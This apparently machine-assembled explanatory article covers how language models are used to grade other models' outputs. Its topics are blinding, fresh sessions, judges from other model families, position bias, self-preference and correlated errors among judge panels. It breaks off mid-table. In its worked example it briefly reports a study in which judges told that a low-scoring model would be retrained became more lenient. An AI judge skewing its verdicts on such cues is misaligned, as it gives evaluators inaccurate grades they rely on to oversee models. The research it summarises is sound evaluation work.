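# Blind, Fresh-Session and Different-Model Judges for Grading Language Model Outputs

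## How one language model grades another, and what the three precautions are for

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers and researchers now routinely use one language model to grade another's output, a practice they call "LLM-as-a-judge". The *judge* is the model that scores, ranks or accepts an output. The *candidate* is the output being graded or, where the context makes it clear, the model that wrote it. A *judge panel* is a group of judges whose verdicts on the same item are combined.

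*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that developers use these verdicts to compare models, to supply the reward signal in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and to filter machine-written training data. People who run judges therefore now take three precautions. They hide who wrote the candidate, start the judge in a new session, and use a judge from a different model family. Similar precautions have spread to distant fields. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of ways to get web pages cited in AI search results, recommends separate model families for writer and judge, a judge blind to the experimental condition, a random order of answers, and a sample checked by people.

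### What a program can settle without a judge

Some grading requires no opinion. A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. An answer key shows whether a final number is right. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Researchers can also use these results as *gold labels*, the verdicts they treat as correct when they test a judge. People have to supply the gold labels when no program can.

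Each of these checks is narrow. A unit test covers only the inputs somebody thought of, and an answer key will pass a right number reached by wrong reasoning. Lean has a subtler gap. It can verify a proof mechanically once the theorem's formal statement is fixed, but no program can confirm *semantic faithfulness*, which is whether a formal or rewritten statement means the same thing as its source. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) faced this problem in building a system that translates research mathematics into Lean. The system uses judges to assess faithfulness, partly through *back-translation*, in which a model turns the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, so that the two can be compared.

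Most of what people ask of language models is even harder to check mechanically. No program can decide whether an explanation is clear or advice is useful. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording an output shares with a reference text, which works badly when a question has many good answers. Human graders can handle such questions, but they are slow and must be paid. A language model judge is cheap by comparison. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), five judges from 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand comparisons, including a short explanation of each verdict.

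### Origin and formats

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made it respectable to use one language model to grade another. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including roleplay and mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and both GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader in 85% of the cases where both named a winner, while two human graders agreed with each other in 81%. When ties were counted, including verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, these well-known figures fell to 66% and 63%, so GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

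Zheng and colleagues described three ways to put the question, and a fourth has become common since.

In single-answer scoring, the judge receives one answer and returns a number, for example from 1 to 10. This takes one call per answer and scales well, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may drift when someone changes the judge.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This makes small differences easier to detect, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs per question, or 90 calls if the judge sees each pair twice. A judge can also rank a longer list of answers at once.

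Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to either format. In a small mathematics test, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when given a solution it had produced earlier without seeing the candidate answers. A reference suits questions with one right answer. For news summaries, which can be written well in many ways, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the article.

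The fourth format is the rubric, a list of separate criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and each task can have its own list. The judge doesn't have to compare outputs or choose a number on a vague scale. Other rubrics use numerical scores and define each one.

### The order of the answers

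None of the three precautions addresses *position bias*, the tendency of a judge comparing two answers to favor one for its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had one model answer each question twice, then had a judge compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart.

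Estimates of how much of this persists in current models vary with the study and the material tested. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers in 439 pairs and subtracted the changes that simply repeating the prompt produces. By this measure, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older OpenAI models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped. Their judges were somewhat older, but the task was also harder, because the summaries were equal in length and close to paraphrases of one another, and the judges could not call a tie. In most settings the judges favored the summary next to the article in the prompt, whether it came first or last. The most likely explanation is that judges rely on position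 when they find little else to base a verdict on. Strong models are also affected. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models pick the original research design over an altered one and found that they often succeeded in one order and failed in the other, with Claude Opus 4.6 showing one of the most visible effects.

Swapping the order of two answers can show whether a judge has position bias or is only indecisive. Suppose a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, regardless of order. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this bound to a panel of four open-weight judges, models whose parameters anyone can download. Swapping the answers reversed 55.4% of all verdicts and 78.8% of those from Google's Gemma 2, rates too high for indecision alone to explain. A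 judge would match Gemma's rate if it ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time.

Position bias has two standard remedies. *Order randomization* shows the answers in random order, so that position favours neither model over many items, though it may still decide any single verdict. The other remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice, with a split counted as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and, as Awuni and colleagues point out, discards any real preference the judge had on the split pairs. That loss is probably tolerable, because in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) the first verdicts on pairs that later flipped matched the gold label only 47–51% of the time, against 60–69% for stable pairs. Letting the judge declare a tie from the start also helps. Zarei and colleagues cut the disagreement between orders by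 44–65% when they combined that option with criterion-by-criterion reasoning. The order of score options in a rubric needs similar care, since Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) that judges favour scores at particular places in the list.

### Cleaning up one grading request

Suppose a publisher wants about a hundred words for twelve-year-olds on how a wing keeps an aeroplane up, and two models, P and Q, each write a draft. P's draft says that the air above the curved wing has further to travel, so it speeds up to rejoin the air below at the back edge, and that this faster air presses less on the wing. Q's draft says that the wing turns air downwards and the air pushes the wing up in return. P's explanation is a well-known schoolbook error. The two streams don't have to meet again, and the upper one arrives first.

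An editor now asks Model P to choose, in the session where P wrote its draft. Besides the task and the two drafts, the judge's input holds these things:

- the names of the two models, each above its draft;
- the whole chat in which P wrote and defended its draft;
- an earlier grader's score, 4 out of 10 for Q's draft;
- a note that the model with the low score will go back for retraining.

The first precaution, *blinding*, removes from the judge's input anything that states or suggests who wrote the candidate, including names, a sign-off at the end of a draft, or a remark such as "as a model made by" some company.

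The next precaution is a *clean context*, a new session that contains only the task, the grading criteria and the candidate, without the chat that produced the candidate. That chat reveals the author, and it also contains P's arguments for its draft, which would remain if only the author's name were deleted. The candidate itself can contain similar traces. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues remove the comments that the writing model leaves in its Lean code before a judge receives it, because the comments might influence the verdict.

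The clean context also removes the earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that revision notes with a low earlier score lowered the ratings of seven of eight judges. A warning to disregard the notes did not reduce the effect on the scoring task where it was tried. The retraining note must be removed for a similar reason. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that such a note made the judges they tested more lenient, by up to 7.1 percentage points on a set of harmful requests.

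After the first two precautions, the judge is still Model P, reading a draft in its own style. The third precaution is to use a different model as the judge. The editor should pick one from a *model family* that wrote neither draft, meaning a group of models from one developer that share architecture, training data or ancestry. This is meant to avoid *self-preference*, where a judge rates its own model's output higher than its quality warrants, and *family preference*, where it does the same for other models in its family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding the names did not remove self-preference in grading medical answers. A judge from a different family may still be biased. If Q had been trained on text written by the new judge or another model in its family, the judge might favor Q, which researchers call *preference leakage*.

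Cleaning the judge's input can remove too much. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that answered, from three retrieved passages, that the cost of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined. A judge that received only the answer found no error in any of three runs. When the same judge also received the passages, it pointed to the price range in the first one. In their tests, a cheap judge with the source beat an expensive judge without it. Anything the candidate had to respect is part of the task, so it stays in the judge's input, which here means keeping the publisher's list of words that twelve-year-olds know.

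The full input now looks like this:

> **Task:** Explain to a twelve-year-old, in about 100 words, how a wing keeps an aeroplane up. Use only words from the attached list.
>
> **Material:** the publisher's word list.
>
> **Criteria:** Is the physics right? Would a twelve-year-old follow it? Does it keep to the length and the word list?
>
> **Answer A:** the text of one draft.
>
> **Answer B:** the text of the other draft.
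>
> **Instructions:** Judge only what is written. Do not try to work out who wrote either answer. Give brief reasons for each criterion, then a verdict: A, B or equal.

The remaining steps happen outside the judge's input. A program randomly chooses which draft to label A and keeps the key that links letters to authors. The same judge then gets the pair again in reverse order, in another new session, so that its first verdict cannot influence its second. If the editor wants three judges, each has its own sessions and random order, and none receives another's verdict. Ansari and colleagues ran their medical comparison in much the same way. They hid the authors, randomized the order for every judge and question, and told the judges not to infer which model had written what.

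### Leakage and shared mistakes

All of this work guards against *judge leakage*, which is any route by which something other than the candidate's merit reaches the verdict, such as a name, a session history or shared training data. *Error correlation* is the tendency of judges to be wrong on the same items. The two drafts about the wing show the difference:

- Leakage: a judge picks the draft with the schoolbook error when P's name stands above it, and the other draft when the name is gone.
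- Error correlation: three judges from three families, with no names in sight, all pick the draft with the schoolbook error, because all three learned physics from the same schoolbooks.

In the second case every judge is impartial, so the editor could swap the authors without changing any verdict. But all three judges are wrong, and their agreement makes the mistake look well supported. Because the number of judges overstates the evidence here, researchers use the *effective number of judges*, meaning how many independent judges would carry as much information as the actual panel. For three judges that always err together, that number is one.

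The two faults also call for different tests. An experimenter can detect a name's influence without knowing which draft is better, by keeping the text fixed, changing the name and checking whether the verdict changes. Detecting shared mistakes requires gold labels, because a unanimous panel's votes look the same whether it is right or wrong. A cleaner request doesn't fix shared mistakes either. A page of correct physics among the materials might have helped the editor, but a fourth judge taught from the same schoolbooks would have added another vote for the wrong answer.

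## Four views of what separate judges can establish

The fourth judge in the wing example was useless because it had learned from the same schoolbooks as the other three. Researchers disagree about how often this happens with real judges, and so about what an evaluator gains by adding judges, using judges from a different model family, or hiding which model wrote each output. There are broadly four views, and some researchers hold more than one.

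### Diverse panels

Supporters of panels expect judges to have different biases. One judge scores long answers higher, another scores them lower, and each gives higher scores to answers from its own model family. If the judges come from several families, averaging their scores should partly cancel these biases.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere tested this idea in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Most evaluators at the time used one large judge, usually GPT-4. The team asked whether three smaller models could do better: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge graded alone, and a simple rule then combined the verdicts.

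Five of the six test sets tested question answering. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and one version of HotpotQA needed a single search of Wikipedia, while Bamboogle and a second version of HotpotQA needed several. Each judge received the question, a short reference answer and the candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. The verdict with the most votes became the panel's verdict. To produce the gold labels, Cohere's professional annotators read about 3,100 answers without seeing the models' names and decided whether each contained the reference answer.

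Verga and colleagues measured agreement with these people using Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which judge and human agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first row of the table shows results for a program that only checks whether the candidate answer contains the reference answer's wording. GPT-4 did not judge the last two sets.

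| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA, one search | Bamboogle | HotpotQA, several searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.886 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.898 | 0.849 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.871 |

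The panel came first on two sets and second on the other three. The best single judge was Haiku on some sets and Command R on others, so the panel's main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which judge to pick.

GPT-4's poor result was partly due to the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was checking answers against its own knowledge instead of just comparing them with the reference. With a new prompt telling it not to overthink or worry about facts in the outside world, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt sharply lowered GPT-3.5's kappa, to 0.509, which brought the panel down to 0.699, below GPT-4. When each used the better of the two prompts, the panel still scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.763 to 0.725.

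The sixth set used 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The judges compared each model's answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 baseline, and the panel averaged their scores. The panel's ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from visitors' votes, compared with 0.883 for its two best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the visitors ranked it fourth. With only nine models, a few swapped places can change these correlations considerably.

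The panel also reduced favouritism. On the questions that needed several searches, Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each judge reported for a model with the accuracy the annotators found. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 for the panel, the smallest of any grader, and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the largest. On Bamboogle, the models that also served as judges scored themselves more generously than the other judges did. The whole panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

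These are good results on a fairly easy kind of judging, since in five of the six sets the judges only had to check whether an answer matched a reference. Verga and colleagues did not test mathematics or reasoning, and they did not settle how to choose a panel's members.

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) make a more ambitious case in *CoEval*. In their system, models write the test questions, answer them and grade one another, with no human labels. They argue that which models are on a panel matters more than how many there are. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18) and the small open model SmolLM2 gave them higher ones (+0.23), while the average of four judges showed almost no length bias (+0.01). As they admit, the stronger judges penalised length and the weaker ones rewarded it, so the biases may have cancelled out as much because the judges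 differed in ability as because they came from different companies.

Apartsin and Aperstein's best argument for a panel applies when the evaluator has no labels. They compared four judges with automatic reference scores on coding and summarization tasks and found correlations from −0.04 to 0.31. The panel's average reached only 0.24, less than the best judge, but the best judge changed with the task, and an evaluator couldn't have identified it without labels. The system can also weight each judge by its agreement with the others. When they added three deliberately broken judges, this weighting reduced the broken judges' influence to almost nothing. It failed when five bad judges shared one error and outnumbered four good ones, because the bad judges then looked like the consensus. They rely on using judges from different vendors to prevent this.

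Other authors in 2026 still favour panels of judges from different model families. Ansari and colleagues recommend them for medical evaluation. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so that averaging reduces any one company's effect. This looks sensible because nearly all the self-preference it measured came from the Google judge. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with a three-judge panel, Gemini 3.1 Pro used alone was the least stable judge and the furthest from the human annotators.

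An evaluator who accepts this view uses judges from several developers and prioritizes variety over size. Apartsin and Aperstein add that a judge should not contribute to the score of a model from its own family.

### Shared mistakes

Much of the appeal of panels comes from the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time and the judges err independently. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine 90%. But if all nine always err on the same cases, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

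Correlation sceptics think that language models are much closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven families carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more often they give the same wrong answer, even when they come from different companies. This is a problem for evaluators, who want accurate models on their panels.

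The overlap may extend beyond ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. Shared training is one possible cause, but the human raters may also have followed conventions missing from the rubric. If so, clarifying the rubric would help more than adding another judge.

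Kohli advises evaluators to report the effective number of judges and to treat results with caution when that number is less than half the panel's size. The first five of the nine judges supplied 90% of the panel's independent information, so there was little reason to use the other four. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and candidate model against known answers, because a judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself.

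### Accuracy before family

Measurement sceptics question whether judges really favour their own answers, the bias that using a judge from another model family is meant to remove. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also pick a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, which looks like favouritism when the answer is its own.

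Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that when capable models preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly the better ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) replaced judges' own inferior answers with other models' inferior answers to the same questions. This control accounted for nearly 90% of the self-preference they had measured.

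Chen and colleagues found that models that were good at solving a task were usually good at judging it. They advise testing a model on the task before using it as a judge, choosing larger models, and having the judge reason before it gives a verdict. A system that covers many subjects could send each item to the judge that is strongest in that subject. Their criteria do not include the judge's model family.

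Strong judges made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were more likely to prefer their own wrong answer to a correct one. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict helped less consistently than Chen and colleagues had reported. They neither deny that self-preference exists nor recommend a particular kind of judge.

### Ground truth first

The fourth view is that judges can extend human labels or formal checks but cannot replace them. Correcting for a judge's errors requires measuring them first, and that takes gold labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to a company testing a new model that is stronger than every available judge. In their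 experiments, Dorner and colleagues saved fewer labels than the theorem allows.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's verdicts as the truth, and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. To illustrate the basic idea, suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and a judge passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge passes 60 answers, which overstates the model's accuracy by ten percentage points. An evaluator who knows the two rates can work back to 50, but needs answers whose correctness is already known to learn those rates.

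*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, calls human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks. It acknowledges that a second group of experts would produce different numbers, and that nobody can add newer models to the comparison once the original experts have gone. Human labels are scarce even for critics of model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for deterministic checks, but human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in its test suite. A model calibrated on those experts labelled the other 39.

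The advice is to use a program wherever a program can settle the question, pay for human labels where it can't, and use the judge to extend those labels to more items.

### Where the advice fits together

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether the evaluator has gold labels. Labels let an evaluator find the most accurate judge, measure how far the judges' errors overlap and correct for their error rates. None of this is possible without them, so a mixed panel is then a reasonable way to limit the harm from picking a bad judge.

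The cases for and against panels also partly concern different faults, since judges from three families can dilute one another's favouritism and still share a mistake. Verga and colleagues reported each judge's results separately, and the panel sometimes beat every one of its members. Kohli therefore isn't quite right to say that their findings don't contradict his because they compared the panel with the average judge and he compared it with the best one. Even so, on the five question-answering sets, the panel and its best member were never more than 0.015 apart, and judges with heavily overlapping errors could easily produce so small a gain.

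Some projects combine the approaches. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts a piece of database code only if every judge on a committee approves it, then measures how well this rule works by running the code. *M-GATE* and *CAREBench* compare their panels' judgments with those of people.

### Where the views part

Four disputes remain.

- Is the favouritism real? Roytburg and colleagues put most of it down to judges' uncertainty on questions they had got wrong themselves. Awuni and colleagues found that judges in all four families they tested gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave those answers, and human verdicts on quality did not explain the overall gap. Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge and changed the author, whereas Awuni and colleagues kept the candidates and changed the judge. A judge that merely shares its family's misconceptions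 could look biased in the second design.

- Do blinding and fresh sessions help? Both leave the candidate's style in place, so they will do little if judges favour text that resembles their own. Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference was, if anything, slightly weaker when the names were showing. A fresh session may also lose information that the judge needed.

- Do families err independently? Apartsin and Aperstein say that vendor diversity supplies the independence their method needs, which is what Kohli disputes. Their own data can support either side. On science questions with an answer key, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave identical verdicts on every answer, which Apartsin and Aperstein read as independent judges converging on the truth. But the verdicts did not match the key perfectly (the correlation was 0.86), so wherever one judge departed from it, all three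 did.

- What can settle meaning? No program can confirm semantic faithfulness, and several judges may share a misreading. People are the obvious authority, yet they disagree too. Kohli took the majority vote of 100 annotators as the gold label and concedes that on contested items it may record what most people preferred, with no correct answer behind it.

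## Do judges favour answers from their own model or family?

To show that a judge unfairly favours its own answers, a researcher must estimate how an unbiased judge would have judged them. Much of the disagreement about favouritism comes from researchers using different baselines. Early studies mostly counted how often a judge picked its own text. Later ones compared that count with an answer key, with the same judge's votes for other models' mistakes, or with other judges' votes for the same text. With these comparisons, the apparent bias often shrank, and sometimes it appeared in different models.

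### Recognising its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then read one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, with no names attached, and was asked either which was better or which it had written. The researchers asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's confidence in its answers.

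GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also tended to prefer their own summaries, and quality couldn't fully explain the preference. For every pair of judges, the support each gave its own summaries against the other's added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each gave their own summaries 60% support, for example, the total would be 120%. The two models' summaries can't each be better than the other's, so at least one judge must be overrating its own.

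Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers took this as support for a causal link, though they acknowledged that a correlation can't prove one. However, the training also made the models more confident in either-or answers of this kind, which alone could push both the recognition and preference scores away from 50%.

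### When the judge's own answer is better

A good model should often prefer its own answers. Suppose one model gets 80% of questions right, a rival gets 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, only the stronger model is right on 40, and only the rival is right on 10. A perfect judge would pick the stronger model's answer in 80% of those 50 cases. If the stronger model is the judge, these correct choices would look like heavy self-preference.

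Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks, which software can mark. Eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. In cases where only one of the two answers was right, when the largest Qwen and Llama judges picked their own answer, it was the right one 95–97% of the time in mathematics and 81–89% of the time on the other tasks. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because a model that always picked its own answer would score 80% in the example above.

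When Qwen2.5-72B, the best performer, had answered a question wrongly, it chose its own answer over a correct one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on multiple choice. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference and suspect that overconfidence causes it. But a judge overconfident in a wrong answer would presumably choose it whoever had written it.

### Swapping in another model's mistake

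Roytburg and colleagues tested exactly that. For a judge *J*, their method goes as follows.

1. Take a question on which *J*'s answer was worse than the answer of a reference model *R*, according to an answer key or another gold label.
2. Have *J* compare the two answers, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model, *K*, whose answer to the same question was also worse than *R*'s. Have *J* compare *K*'s answer with *R*'s, and record the probability that it votes for *K*'s.
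4. Subtract the figure for *K* from the figure for *J*.

In symbols, for a question *x*:

Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, *J*, *R*) − *s*(*x*, *K*, *R*)

Here *s*(*x*, *J*, *R*) is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over *R*'s, and *s*(*x*, *K*, *R*) is the probability that it votes for *K*'s answer over *R*'s. Where several models could serve as *K*, the researchers averaged over them, and then over all the questions. An average above zero means the judge is more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers.

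On the multiple-choice questions, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own inferior answers a 62.0% chance of winning, compared with about 42.7% for other models' inferior answers. So 19.3 of the 62 points depended on which model wrote the answer.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, covering nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, a judge's votes for other models' inferior answers accounted for 89.6% of what those studies would have counted as self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, no self-preference remained or the judge was slightly harder on its own answers. The researchers think this reflects uncertainty, and they support that view with the finding that a judge's votes were about equally uncertain whether the losing answer was its own or another model's.

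The 89.6% mostly reflects a flaw in the older measure. That measure would give a judge that tossed a coin a self-preference of 50%, because the judge would pick its own wrong answers half the time. The new test would reduce that to zero, because the judge would pick other models' wrong answers just as often. The 89.6% doesn't show that the remaining bias is small, and for some large judges it wasn't. Llama-3.3-70B had 23.3 points left on the multiple-choice questions, and Qwen2.5-72B had 20.0 left in mathematics, though that last figure rests on only 20 questions. Small judges often had none left.

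Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary comparisons from the original self-recognition study. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries. This is the opposite of self-preference, but I wouldn't rely on it because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and some of the other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. The two sets of summaries could differ a good deal in quality even if both lost to the summaries they were compared with.

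The same objection applies to the whole method, since one wrong answer can be worse than another. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues kept only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Three of eleven judges still clearly preferred their own version: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight were at or below zero. Both versions ended in the same answer, so belief in that answer can't explain the three positive results, and the difference must have come from something in the reasoning or the wording.

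When the judges reasoned before giving their verdicts, Llama-3.3-70B's remaining bias on multiple choice fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but Qwen2.5-7B's in mathematics rose from 9.4 to 18.9. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested two models built for reasoning and found that both still rated their own answers higher than gold judgments supported.

Nearly all the judges in these experiments came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Roytburg and colleagues added Llama 4 Scout, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but no leading model from 2026.

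### Comparing judges on the same candidate

Awuni and colleagues studied family preference instead. They used four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and no judge graded its own text. Each of the four judges compared all six pairs of candidate families on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). A candidate scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both, and ½ if the winner changed with the order.

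The average scores form a grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family. The obvious way to look for bias is to compare the scores within a row. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620. Each judge's four scores add up to 2, because every comparison awards one point and each candidate takes part in half of the comparisons. The other three families therefore averaged (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460, which is 0.160 below Qwen. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, while the Yi judge, which scored its own family 0.004 below the average of the others, looks fair.

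This comparison is misleading because the whole panel rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. Much of the Qwen judge's apparent bias is agreement with the other judges. Reading down a column avoids this problem because only the judge changes, not the candidate. The Qwen judge scored Qwen's answers 0.076 above the other three judges' average of 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, also 0.076 above the other three judges' average of 0.421.

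| Candidate family | Score from its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges | Row comparison | Column comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.033 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Llama's column figure is 0.034 before rounding.) The algebra shows what goes wrong. Write the score that judge *j* gives candidate *c* as

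*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *γ*(*j*, *c*)

where *b*(*c*) is how far the whole panel rates the candidate above or below average, and *γ*(*j*, *c*) is whatever this judge adds for this candidate in particular. Both terms sum to zero across the four families. For a family *f*, the two comparisons then come to

row: (4/3) × [*b*(*f*) + *γ*(*f*, *f*)]

column: (4/3) × *γ*(*f*, *f*)

Only the row comparison is affected by the candidate's general strength, and in the data its results had a correlation of 0.95 with that strength. Both methods give the same average bias over the four families, 0.067, so the row comparison does not inflate the overall bias, but it attributes that bias to the wrong judges.

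The overall lift of 6.7 points barely changed, to 6.6, when Awuni and colleagues reran smaller judges at higher numerical precision. The human verdicts that did not explain the lift came from two annotators, who agreed on only two thirds of items. The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. It dropped to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge. It rose to 21.1 points among pairs where the judge picked the same winner in both orders, but this selected group comes disproportionately from the more consistent judges.

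A bias of a few points matters when candidates are close. In one snapshot of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which ranks models using an automated judge, the typical gap between adjacent models in the top ten was 1.09 points. The bias and the leaderboard scores are measured on different scales, so this comparison is only rough.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Other studies that compare judges on the same candidates have found both leniency and harshness towards a judge's own model or family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used larger models to judge smaller relatives. Gemma and Llama judges gave their own families 3.8 and 2.6 points more than the other judges did, but the Qwen judge gave its family 2.8 points less. *CAREBench* found modest leniency towards relatives among newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) after allowing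 for each judge's strictness and each candidate's failure rate. In the medical comparison in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Among judges of images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested and a positive bias in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen models.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable family effect. It subtracted human scores and the average leaning of unrelated judges, and the remainder for three model families was at most 0.035 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The format may partly explain this result, because its judges scored answers against rubrics, while Awuni and colleagues had judges choose between two answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared the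 formats on the same instruction-following tasks and found much more self-preference when judges chose between two answers.

Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, tested eight judges while building VCoT-Bench, a benchmark in which models fill in missing steps in proofs that computer programs are correct. The judge decides whether a filled-in step means the same as the original. Xie and Wang counted how often each judge passed a wrong step, using their own agreed verdicts as gold labels.

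| Judge | Wrong steps passed, own family | Wrong steps passed, other families | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
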